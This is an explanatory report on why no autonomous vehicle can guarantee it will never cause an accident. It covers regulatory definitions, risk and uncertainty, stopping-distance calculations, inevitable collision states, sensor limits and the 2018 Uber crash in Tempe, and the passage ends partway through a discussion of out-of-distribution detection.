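# Uncertainty in real-world driving and why no autonomous vehicle can guarantee it will never cause an accident

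## What would it mean for a car never to cause an accident?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that steers, brakes and responds to traffic without a human driver. Engineers and regulators call the equipment that does the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, changing speed, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, responding to events and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

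An ADS does this work in a loop. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sample the surroundings, and software uses the samples to estimate where the car is and what stands or moves near it. From that estimate, the software predicts what each road user may do over the next few seconds, then plans a path and speed to fit. The steering, brakes and motor carry out the first piece of the plan. By then the scene has changed, so the loop starts again. The Commission's regulation puts braking for an emerging hazard on a scale of milliseconds, and choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic on a scale of seconds.

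An error in one step of this loop carries into the steps that follow. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the prediction step can't predict the cyclist's movement, and the planning step may treat an occupied lane as free, even if its plan is flawless given the estimate it received.

Developers build an ADS for a stated set of conditions, its operational design domain (ODD), which may limit the places, weather, time of day and kinds of road or traffic. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. Any promise about crashes applies only within an ODD, and a narrow ODD can make a bold promise look reasonable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits a car that parks itself to 30 km/h and requires it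 to avoid all collisions with anything in or entering its path in the direction of driving. This requirement is an exception to the Commission's ordinary rules for emergencies. Even so, it covers only the direction of driving, since someone else can always back into the car.

Many cars on sale can steer and brake for themselves without having an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that much of the industry uses, reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5 of its scale. At Levels 1 and 2, the human still drives, with help. The UN rules on such assistance, available on EUR-Lex, describe systems that support a driver without replacing one; only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. At Level 3, a person must still take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach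 a safe stop on its own if no one takes over, so it can run with nobody in the driver's seat.

The difference matters because it determines who makes the promise. An assisted car has a driver whose job is to watch the road, but a driverless car doesn't, so any promise about how it drives has to come from the company that built or runs it. As Newly Possible puts it, a developer already promises the public what a feature can do by stating its level and ODD.

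### Three promises

A self-driving car can have every capability its maker promised and still crash. Calling it "safe" may mean that it will never be in a crash, never cause one, or crash less often than human drivers do. Evidence for one of these claims can be almost useless for supporting another.

Regulators have mostly asked for the last of these. The European Commission counts risk as unreasonable when its overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved global rules for ADS. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that its draft regulation on ADS will be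 considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. Neither the European nor the UN text, as described, requires zero crashes.

Crashing less than people do is a weaker promise than it sounds, partly because it depends on which people the car is compared with. The average driver includes the drunk and the exhausted, so a car could beat that average while driving worse than a careful person. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared European, German and British rules and found that the German implementing regulation is inconsistent about the target, implying "as good as" human drivers in one passage and "better" in another.

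The other reason is that the promise is about total harm. Engineers call one version of it a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving should do less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. An ADS could meet that standard while causing some crashes that no competent person would have caused, as long as it prevented more crashes of other kinds. People hurt in the new crashes may reasonably feel that the promise gave them no assurance about their own safety.

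Being in a crash is different from causing one. Suppose a driverless car is travelling down a city street at dusk when a plastic bag blows across the lane. The software classes the bag as a small animal, and the car brakes hard. The driver of the van behind, who is following too closely and looking at a phone, swerves and hits a parked taxi. The driverless car isn't hit and drives on.

The taxi was in the crash but did nothing to cause it. The driverless car touched nobody, but its braking set off the sequence, and the van would have driven on if the car had kept a steady speed. The van driver was in the crash and helped to cause it, and he would very probably carry most of the legal fault because he left himself no room to stop. A court might also blame the company behind the driverless car if braking that hard for a bag was careless. Being involved in a crash, physically causing it and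 being legally at fault are therefore different things, and a record that listed only collisions would omit the driverless car.

A promise never to cause an accident depends on what "cause" means. In the physical sense, a car causes a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. That definition is far too broad. It also makes the taxi a cause, since the van would have had somewhere to go if the kerb had been empty. A car's presence in a lane changes what everyone around it does, and no developer could promise that none of those changes will ever lead to a collision.

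On the legal reading, the promise is that the car will never be at fault. This is more manageable, but it is different from promising that the car will never cause an accident. Fault depends on a standard of conduct that people set and courts apply, often after the event. A company's cars might never be at fault and still cause many crashes like the one above.

The definition worth testing lies between these two. Under it, a car never causes an accident if no accident ever results from its breaking a stated rule of careful driving. The rule must be strict enough for the promise to mean something, but not so strict that the car cannot drive at all.

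### How strong a promise is

The word "never" is a second source of confusion. Strictly speaking, a guarantee that a car will never cause a crash covers every situation the car can meet, so a single counterexample refutes it.

A conditional guarantee is a proof that no accident of a stated kind will occur as long as stated assumptions hold. The assumptions might be that the brakes always deliver a certain deceleration, that the sensors report every vehicle within 100 metres, and that the car in front never reverses. If the brakes fail and the car hits a wall, the proof is still correct, because it assumed working brakes. Whether the proof protects passengers therefore depends on whether its assumptions hold on real roads.

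A probability bound limits how often cars cause crashes but does not rule crashes out. A hypothetical bound might allow at most one caused crash per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 200 million miles a year at exactly that rate would cause two crashes a year on average. If the crashes were independent, the chance of a year with none would be e⁻², or about 14 per cent, so the fleet would cause at least one crash in most years while meeting this strict bound.

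Finally, there are aims, which commit a developer to work towards a result without asserting that it will occur. Aims are often worded like guarantees. A worked example in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) has the safety goal "Collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented." (Vulnerable road users are people such as pedestrians and cyclists.) Engineering teams use a goal like this as the starting point for deriving the car's requirements, and the paper also states that some risk will remain however well the team does.

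A company can guarantee something modest or only aim for something ambitious, so how strongly it commits is independent of what it commits to. Much of the public argument about self-driving cars comes from people mistaking an aim, or a proof that depends on assumptions, for a guarantee.

### Uncertainty, hazard and risk

Uncertainty makes it hard to guarantee that a car will never cause an accident. Nolte and colleagues, using a scheme from the safety researchers Burton and Herd, trace this uncertainty to three sources: the environment is complex and partly unpredictable; observations are noisy and limited in resolution and field of view; and the system itself is complicated and has to draw conclusions from incomplete information.

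Uncertainty can also be divided by whether learning more would reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation that more data of the same kind would not remove. A developer might record ten thousand people standing at a certain kerb and find that three in ten step out. Another ten thousand recordings would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show whether the woman standing there now will step out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. If the developer has no recordings of horse-drawn carts, the software may misjudge how long a cart is or how it turns, and a few hundred recordings would help a great deal.

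The boundary between irreducible variation and missing information is less firm than the definitions make it seem. A better camera might show where the woman is looking, and part of the variation that seemed irreducible would then turn out to have been missing information. That is why the definition refers to data "of the same kind".

Uncertainty matters here because it can lead to harm, and safety engineers have fixed terms for the steps in between. Nolte and colleagues' review quotes an international guide that defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a source of harm. Wherever cars and pedestrians share a street, there is a latent hazard that a car will hit someone. It becomes a hazardous event when the car behaves dangerously near a person, for instance by passing a row of parked vans too fast as a pedestrian is about to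 step out between two of them. Harm follows unless the car brakes in time or the pedestrian jumps back.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a whole ODD, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a recipe: for each scenario the car may meet, multiply the exposure to it, the probability of a crash in it and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results. In symbols,

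R = Σ E(s) × P(s) × S(s),

where s runs over the scenarios, E is how often the car meets a scenario, P is the probability of a crash once it does, and S is how bad the crash would be.

Developers can lower the three factors in different ways. Driving past the parked vans at 30 km/h instead of 50 lowers both P and S, because the car needs less road to stop and hits less hard if it doesn't stop in time. Removing the street from the ODD reduces E for that scenario to zero. But neither measure reduces the risk from other scenarios, some of which are missing from the sum because nobody thought of them.

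The remaining risk is called residual risk, which the vehicle-safety standard ISO 26262, as quoted in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), defines as the risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures. Nolte and colleagues argue in their review that developers can reduce this risk to a tolerable level but cannot eliminate it. Cars operate in a practically open world, so developers cannot foresee every scenario, and a car cautious enough to make up for that would be barely useful as transport. This matters for law because passages of the German regulation require the authorities to withdraw a permit if dangers to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Nolte and colleagues point out that, taken literally, such wording would prohibit automated vehicles altogether.

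That is a good argument against zero risk, but it does not show that a car must sometimes cause an accident. Residual risk is the total from all causes, and the argument is consistent with all of it coming from other people's mistakes, such as vans following too closely or drivers running red lights. In that case, a company could admit that its cars will be in crashes and still promise that they will never cause one.

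This report therefore has to start with involvement in crashes. A short proof shows that even a car with perfect sight and judgement cannot be guaranteed to stay out of every crash, but it doesn't settle whether a car can be guaranteed never to cause one. That harder question depends on how much information a car can have about its surroundings, other people and situations its developers never imagined, and on how much can be proved mathematically despite the gaps in that information. The report then turns to the practical problem of what a developer can offer instead of a guarantee.

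## Can a car that sees everything and makes no mistake avoid every crash?

Better engineering can reduce faults, such as a camera missing a lorry or software misreading a junction, but it can't prevent every crash. Suppose a car's sensors measure the position and speed of everything in view without error, its software never draws a wrong conclusion, and its brakes and steering carry out every command exactly. The car still can't predict the future with certainty or control anyone else, and it still needs time and distance to stop.

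### No action is absolutely safe

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that a car that sees everything and makes no mistake can still crash. They wrote the paper at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. This definition is very demanding because an action fails if a crash could follow, however unlikely the crash is and however badly someone else would have to drive to cause it.

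A car in the middle lane of a motorway can have other cars close in front, behind and on both sides. Whether it brakes, speeds up, steers or carries on as before, the driver on its left can swerve into it a moment later, and it has no free space to escape into. Guaranteeing that a car will avoid every crash is therefore impossible, because in this situation no action is safe against everything the surrounding drivers might do.

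Keeping the car out of that position isn't practical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to it, and that forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Better sensors and software can't rule out such crashes, because they can happen even when the car makes no mistake. It doesn't follow that they are likely, since most drivers stay in their lanes.

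A car may be unable to avoid a crash even when it is stopped. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides and a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. The vehicle could not avoid a collision even with complete knowledge of its surroundings and a negligible reaction time, though it might reduce the force of the impact.

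A crash similar to Goodall's example happened in Phoenix, Arizona, on the morning of 16 November 2026. A car from the driverless taxi service Waymo was stopped at a traffic light when another vehicle hit it. According to a company statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, the impact pushed the Waymo into the neighbouring lane, where it hit a second Waymo, and it also hit the vehicle behind. Surveillance video described in ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* shows an SUV arriving at high speed. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

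Waymo said that the vehicle was doing over 80 mph on a 35 mph road. The company has an interest in that figure, and the police said only that speed may have been a contributing factor. If the figure is roughly right, the stopped car had very little chance of avoiding the crash. At 80 mph a vehicle covers about 36 metres a second. A car that pulls away at 3 m/s² takes about 1.8 seconds to move five metres, roughly its own length, and in that time the other vehicle covers about 65 metres. The Waymo would have had to predict the collision from that distance, then drive past a red light into the junction, where it might have hit somebody else.

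### Stopping distance and impact speed

The boxed-in car is harmed only if somebody else drives badly. But a car can also hit a person who has only stepped off a kerb, because it can't stop instantly.

Let v be the car's speed, t the delay between the obstacle's appearance and the start of braking, and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. During the delay the car travels vt. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) while braking. The total stopping distance is

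d = vt + v²/(2a).

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

If the obstacle appears at a distance s that is shorter than d, and the car can only brake, it hits the obstacle. It has s − vt metres left for braking, and every metre of braking takes 2a off the square of its speed. The impact speed u is therefore

u = √(v² − 2a(s − vt)).

This holds when s is greater than vt. If the obstacle is closer than that, the car hits it at full speed before the brakes act.

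Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), takes half a second before its brakes act, and then slows at 7 m/s². It covers 6.7 metres during the delay and 12.8 metres while braking, so it needs 19.5 metres to stop. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, only 3.3 metres remain when the brakes begin to act, and the car hits the person at about 11.5 m/s (26 mph).

Better sensors and faster computers can shorten the delay. Even with no delay, the car would need 12.8 metres to stop and would hit the person at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph). Quick reactions are still worth having, because a collision at that speed is much less dangerous. The braking distance depends on the brakes and on the grip between tyre and road. On a slippery surface, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², it exceeds 22 metres. Swerving may help if the next lane is free, but somebody may be in it, or the pedestrian may run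 the same way.

### Inevitable collision states

By the time the car in this example began to brake, the collision was already certain unless the car had room to swerve. Roboticists call this condition an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004) define it in *Inevitable collision states* as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The state includes speed as well as position. In a textbook section called *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a robotic vehicle that is two metres from a large wall and heading for it at 100 km/h, too fast to avoid hitting it. At very low speeds, the inevitable collision states are nearly the same as the states of actual contact. As speed rises, there are far more of them.

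A car that never entered an inevitable collision state would never crash, so a planner could try to avoid all such states. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, worked out what that takes in the simplest case, a point moving along a line. To avoid a fixed object, the point must begin braking at least v²/(2a) away, the braking distance derived above. If the object is approaching at speed w, the required distance becomes (v + w)²/(2a), because the point has to stop and then reverse until it is retreating as fast as the object advances. For two cars approaching each other at 13.4 m/s, with the same braking as before, that distance is 51 metres instead of 12.8, and the car that reverses also needs an empty road behind it.

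Fraichard drew three conditions from examples like this. A robot must consider its own dynamics, consider how other objects will move, and look ahead without any time limit, or at least until it reaches a safe destination. With a shorter horizon, a collision may already be unavoidable before the robot can foresee it.

Perfect sensors don't meet the condition about other objects, because they detect only where those objects are now. In a later article for *ERCIM News*, Fraichard says that he and his colleagues could design motion strategies that prevent every collision if they had an accurate model of the future. A car with that model would have taken a different street through Phoenix on 16 November. No real car has such a model, and Fraichard considers two substitutes.

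A planner that can't know where other road users will go can assume that every object may go anywhere it can physically reach. This could guarantee safety in theory, but the reachable areas soon grow so large that the planner has no safe place left to send its own car. A person who can run at 5 m/s may be anywhere within 5 metres after one second and within 20 metres after four, and the area for a car grows faster still. The planner can instead estimate how probable each future position is. That suits real traffic much better, but then the planner can only minimise the risk of a collision and can't formally guarantee that none will happen.

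To guarantee anything about a car that still has to drive in traffic, a developer has to assume that other people won't do everything they physically could. For instance, the developer might assume that the car in front never brakes harder than a stated limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if it does, their proof fails and there may be an accident. Without any limit, the following car has to treat every car ahead as though it were already standing still, and traffic can't flow normally.

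A good driving record doesn't show that a robot is free of this problem. Fraichard examined robots that had guided museum visitors or carried people through crowds without noticeable collision problems, and found that all their navigation methods broke at least one of his conditions. He conjectured that the people nearby had avoided the robots. Whether or not he was right, self-driving cars benefit every day from other people who brake, wait or step back.

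### Three gaps in an unconnected car's knowledge

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) argues that these limits affect ordinary city driving as well as emergencies. The paper assumes that the car has perfect sensing and perception, although its sensors can't see through a truck, and that it has no radio link to other vehicles or roadside equipment.

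The paper's main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. A queue of vehicles waiting to turn the other way hides the lane that the car has to cross. The worst case is an oncoming driver just out of sight when the car starts its turn. In the paper's geometry, that driver first sees the turning car 12 metres before the point where their paths cross, and has to stop within that distance. With a very quick human reaction of 0.7 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the driver can do this only at 17 mph or less. At 25 mph, the driver would need more than 23 metres. Traffic with right of way typically moves faster than 17 mph, so the turning car can't guarantee a safe turn.

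Shetty and colleagues then ask whether the car could accept a small risk instead. They set the limit at the crash rate of the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this kind, which they estimate at 1.4 per 100,000 obstructed turns. To stay within that limit, the car has to be confident that oncoming cars are rare before it turns. In their model, it would have to watch an empty lane for 443 seconds, or more than seven minutes, to be that confident.

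The 443-second wait depends heavily on the level of confidence required. The calculation allows only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a lane that is too busy will look empty for that long. With a 1 in 20 chance, the same formula would give about 144 seconds. The model also assumes the car starts with no knowledge of traffic at that junction, which a company with months of recordings wouldn't need to assume. The conclusion that no guarantee is possible is much more robust than the waiting time, since it requires only one fast car behind the queue. The paper also applies similar reasoning to pedestrians hidden by other vehicles.

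The second case is a driver who runs a red light. Detectors at an intersection in North Bethesda, Maryland, recorded violations for a year. From these records, Shetty and colleagues estimated that each time the lights changed, the chance of someone on the northbound approach running the red was 11 per cent around four in the morning and 32 per cent around noon. They then calculated how often the violator and a car with right of way would be in the same part of the intersection at the same time. Engineers call this a conflict, meaning that the cars would crash unless somebody braked or swerved.

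This part of the paper proves less than its left-turn analysis. Most conflicts don't end in crashes, and the calculation doesn't show that an alert car with a clear view would be unable to brake. Still, the danger is real, even for a self-driving car outside the violator's path. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 January 2026, a car ran a red light and hit a second car that had a green one, according to the preliminary police account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. The impact pushed both cars into two Waymos.

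The third case is joining a freeway. The car needs a gap between a vehicle ahead and a vehicle behind, and it can't be certain what either driver will do. Shetty and colleagues calculate how long the gap must be if the driver ahead brakes to a stop, and how long it must be if the driver behind also accelerates before noticing the merging car. They compare the results with gaps observed on US Highway 101 during a morning rush hour.

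| Time | Observed gap | Gap needed if the driver ahead stops | Gap needed if the driver behind also accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 43 m | 52 m | 94 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 36 m | 46 m | 84 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 27 m | 41 m | 76 m |

The observed gaps are too short to guarantee a safe merge under either assumption. A car that merged only when safety was guaranteed would have to wait on the ramp for an unusually large gap, while drivers around it merged by relying on one another to behave sensibly. Shetty and colleagues conclude that errors in predicting that behaviour will result in crashes. The gap figures alone don't establish this, because a merge can end safely without a guarantee, but the many merging crashes each year make it plausible.

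The left turn and the merge also differ from the boxed-in car because the car itself moves into someone else's path. If a crash follows, its developer can't simply blame another driver's mistake, so these two cases are relevant to the promise never to cause an accident as well as the promise never to be in one.

### What communication would repair

Shetty and colleagues propose sending cars this missing information by radio. For the left turn, a roadside sensor could detect oncoming cars hidden by the queue. On a road with a 30 mph limit, a sensor 56 metres before the crossing point would give even a slow-reacting driver enough room to stop. At a signal, equipment could detect a car crossing the stop line on red and broadcast a warning, so that a car with right of way could brake, or clear the junction faster if already inside it. On the freeway, vehicles could coordinate a merge beforehand,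 so the joining car would no longer have to guess what the others intended.

This would help a lot, because in all three cases somebody else has the missing information. But installing the sensors on roads and the equipment in vehicles would take a lot of time and money. Shetty and colleagues also warn that a car that relies on outside messages can be attacked by people who send false ones.

Communication can't help when the car lacks room or time rather than information. A warning about the vehicle approaching in Phoenix would not have made room beside the stopped Waymo. If someone steps off the kerb 10 metres away, the car still needs 12.8 metres to brake, even if a message reports it immediately. A driver who has agreed to let a car merge may also look down at a phone and fail to slow.

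### Driving very slowly, or staying parked

One might object that this assumes the car has to keep up with traffic. If safety came first, it could drive slowly enough to stop for anything.

Slowing down helps. With the delay and braking used above, a car travelling at just under 20 mph can stop within 10 metres, so it wouldn't have hit the person in the earlier example. But people also step out at much shorter distances. To stop within one metre, the car would have to travel at about 3.6 mph, a brisk walking pace. A five-mile trip that takes ten minutes at 30 mph would then take well over an hour. Few people would choose such a car, and those who kept driving themselves would still have the crashes it was supposed to prevent.

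Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic. Driving at a crawl also protects only against what the car might run into, not against a vehicle that comes from behind or from the side, and a slower car has a harder time getting out of the way.

Goodall points out that a driverless car under a strict rule against injuring people might refuse to shift into gear, because entering traffic always carries some risk. Shetty and colleagues call staying in the garage "guaranteed to be safe" but clearly untenable. Even if that guarantee holds in a garage, it doesn't hold at a kerb or a traffic light, as the Phoenix crash showed. Any car that carries people has to stop in places where others can reach it.

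Some roboticists have therefore settled for a weaker guarantee. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) accept that absolute safety is impossible to guarantee in general for a robot with a limited view among unknown moving objects. They aim instead for passive motion safety, which means the robot will be at rest if a collision takes place. If every moving object kept to this rule, there would be no collisions, since at least one of the two objects in a collision must be moving. A single car that keeps to it among human drivers gets much less protection. The first Waymo in Phoenix was at rest when the SUV hit it, and three people went to hospital.

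## What can a car not know about what is around it?

No real car has the perfect sensors assumed so far. A real car has to infer what is on the road from partial and noisy measurements, and a wrong inference could lead it to cause an accident.

### Hidden road users

A camera can't see through a parked van. Engineers call this occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view by an object, and the obvious remedy is to slow down. A car won't hit a stationary obstacle just out of view if it can stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. Setting the stopping distance derived earlier equal to that stretch, s, and solving for speed gives the fastest the car can go:

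v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as).

A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within a clear view of 5 metres if it is travelling at no more than about 12 mph. If the clear view is only 2 metres, the limit is about 6 mph. Views that short are common on streets lined with parked vans, where somebody could be standing in the next gap.

The formula treats such a person as being in the car's path as soon as they come into view, which is a little pessimistic. If the car passes 1.5 metres from the vans, someone walking out at 1.5 m/s takes one second to reach its path, which is longer than the delay before braking. A child running at 4 m/s takes less than 0.4 seconds. A child ran out like this in front of a Waymo in Santa Monica in January 2026. Passing further from the vans gives the child further to run and lets the sensors see deeper into the gaps, but a narrow street may not have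 room for this.

The formula is too optimistic about hidden traffic because that traffic may be coming towards the car, as in the left turn across a hidden lane. But a car that always assumed the worst about such traffic could never pull out. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the formal model of careful driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users keep within set speeds. It also lets the car assume that a child behind a parked vehicle won't cut into the car's path.

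If the developer sets strict assumptions, the car has to slow to 6 mph again, but with generous ones it can pass the vans at normal speed and hit a child while following every rule of the model. Data on how often children run out can inform the choice of assumptions, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the car may impose on people its sensors can't detect.

Vehicles ahead can also hide stopped ones. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, so it would have to stay that far behind the car in front to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it. Drivers commonly leave much less space. RSS lets the following car assume that the one in front is keeping its own safe distance. If the car in front instead swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the following car may hit the stopped vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede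 that nobody may then be clearly responsible.

### What each sensor misses

On an open road, a car's view is limited by the range of its sensors. By the same formula, a clear view of 100 metres allows a speed of about 76 mph on a dry road. If fog cuts the view to 30 metres, the speed drops to 39 mph, or to 30 mph if the road is also slippery enough to limit braking to 4 m/s².

A sensor's range depends on the object being detected as well as on the sensor, so no single number describes it. A lidar that sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees leaves gaps of about 35 centimetres between pulses at 100 metres. Each sweep puts seven points on a person half a metre wide at 20 metres, but may put only one or two on the same person at 100 metres. The software has to determine from those one or two points whether anything is there.

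Small percentage errors in position also matter more at a distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking immediately at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but needn't brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions may be only five metres apart, which is little more than 3 per cent of the distance to the vehicle.

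*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) compares the weaknesses of cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras give the most detail about what an object is, but they can estimate its distance only indirectly. Glare, low sun, raindrops on the lens and the loss of contrast in fog degrade the picture. Lidar measures distance well and works in the dark, but fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses, which shortens its range and reduces the number of points it records. Surfaces that absorb most of its light may return no echo. Radar copes much better with darkness and bad weather. Its typical error is to detect a "ghost", an object that isn't there, when radio waves bounce off several surfaces on their way back. Dirt on its cover also weakens the signal.

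Other faults come from the equipment. Vibration can shift one sensor relative to another, so that they place the same cyclist in different spots, and a clock error can have the same effect. Faults can also combine, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture and the crack and condensation together scatter light in ways that neither would alone. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data, at four levels of severity. Developers can use it to test how well their perception software works despite these faults, but not to estimate how often the faults occur on the road.

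### Missed objects and false alarms

Detection software gives each possible object a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the car treats it as real. Suppose a drifting plastic bag scores 0.40 and a child half hidden by a bin scores 0.35. The car would brake for both at a threshold of 0.30 and for neither at 0.45, but no threshold would make it brake only for the child. A better sensor or a better-trained network may separate the two scores. Without such an improvement, the developer can reduce missed objects only by accepting more false alarms.

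Braking for everything is unsafe because a needless hard stop can cause a collision behind the car, as in the earlier plastic bag example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore count both missed objects and ghosts (detected objects that don't exist) as dangerous sensing mistakes.

False alarms are hard to suppress because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the software checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and raises a false alarm in only one check in a million. The car will still make a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If real emergencies arise once in 1,000 hours, it will make about 36 false stops for every justified one. The developer can require an object to appear in several checks in a row before the car brakes, which removes many false alarms. But each extra check delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

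### The Tempe crash

Uber's engineers faced this choice when they built the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

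| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
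| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car recorded no sensor failure, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres from her. It needed about 38 metres to stop from 44 mph, assuming the delay and braking used above.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software failed to predict her path. Every time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and lost her history of movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

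The software finally determined that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled almost 19 metres during that pause. Even afterwards, the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an unavoidable collision, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph. The impact-speed formula gives less than 20 mph if the brakes had acted at full permitted strength as soon as the software detected the emergency, and about 31 mph with a half-second delay.

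Uber had relied on its operator to deal with emergencies, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In a simulation by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors.

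This was an experimental system, and after the crash Uber changed it to keep an object's history when the label changed. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is plausible, although software is much easier to fix for a known crash than for a future one.

### Confident mistakes

The Tempe software kept reclassifying what it had detected, which was a sign of trouble. A neural network, a program that learns to recognise objects from labelled examples, can also give the same wrong answer with high confidence, without any such sign.

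A network can misclassify an unfamiliar object with high confidence, partly because of how it reports its results. In a common design, the last step turns the network's scores into percentages that add up to 100 across a fixed list of classes. If the list is car, cyclist and pedestrian, the network has to divide the percentages among those three even when the object is a horse-drawn cart. Developers can add a class for other objects, but the network learns that class from examples too, and those may not resemble the cart. Training teaches the network where the boundaries between classes lie, and it reports high confidence for an object far from every boundary, even if the object looks like nothing in the training data.

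One remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the network's confidence percentages until they match how often it is right. If a calibrated network labels 1,000 objects with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 of the labels should be correct. Calibration makes the percentages more reliable on average, but only for data similar to the data the developer used to adjust them.

Developers can also train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting points, and compare their outputs. If every network gives a distant figure a 60 per cent chance of being a cyclist, the picture is probably ambiguous. If half confidently classify it as a cyclist and half as a signpost, the training data probably wasn't enough to distinguish the two. Disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. But networks trained on the same recordings can be affected by the same gap in the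 data and all give the same wrong answer.

### Can a car learn to recognise what it has never seen?

If a car could reliably detect unfamiliar objects, it could slow down or keep its distance from them. Researchers call this kind of detection "out-of-distribution", where the "distribution" is the pattern of data the network learned from.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm is guaranteed to learn this skill, and Fang and colleagues extended the analysis in 2024. The algorithm trains only on familiar data, then has to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. They count the task as learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

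Without restrictions on those combinations, the task is not learnable for any family that offers at least two ways of dividing familiar from unfamiliar. For example, two cities could supply exactly the same training data but contain different unfamiliar objects. The algorithm would then behave the same way in both, although the best behaviour may differ. The problem is worst when familiar and unfamiliar objects can produce the same image, because the classifier must then get one of them wrong.

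Ruling out such overlaps doesn't rescue the task in general. Fang and colleagues prove that it is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every possible input, some classifier in the family would flag it as unfamiliar.
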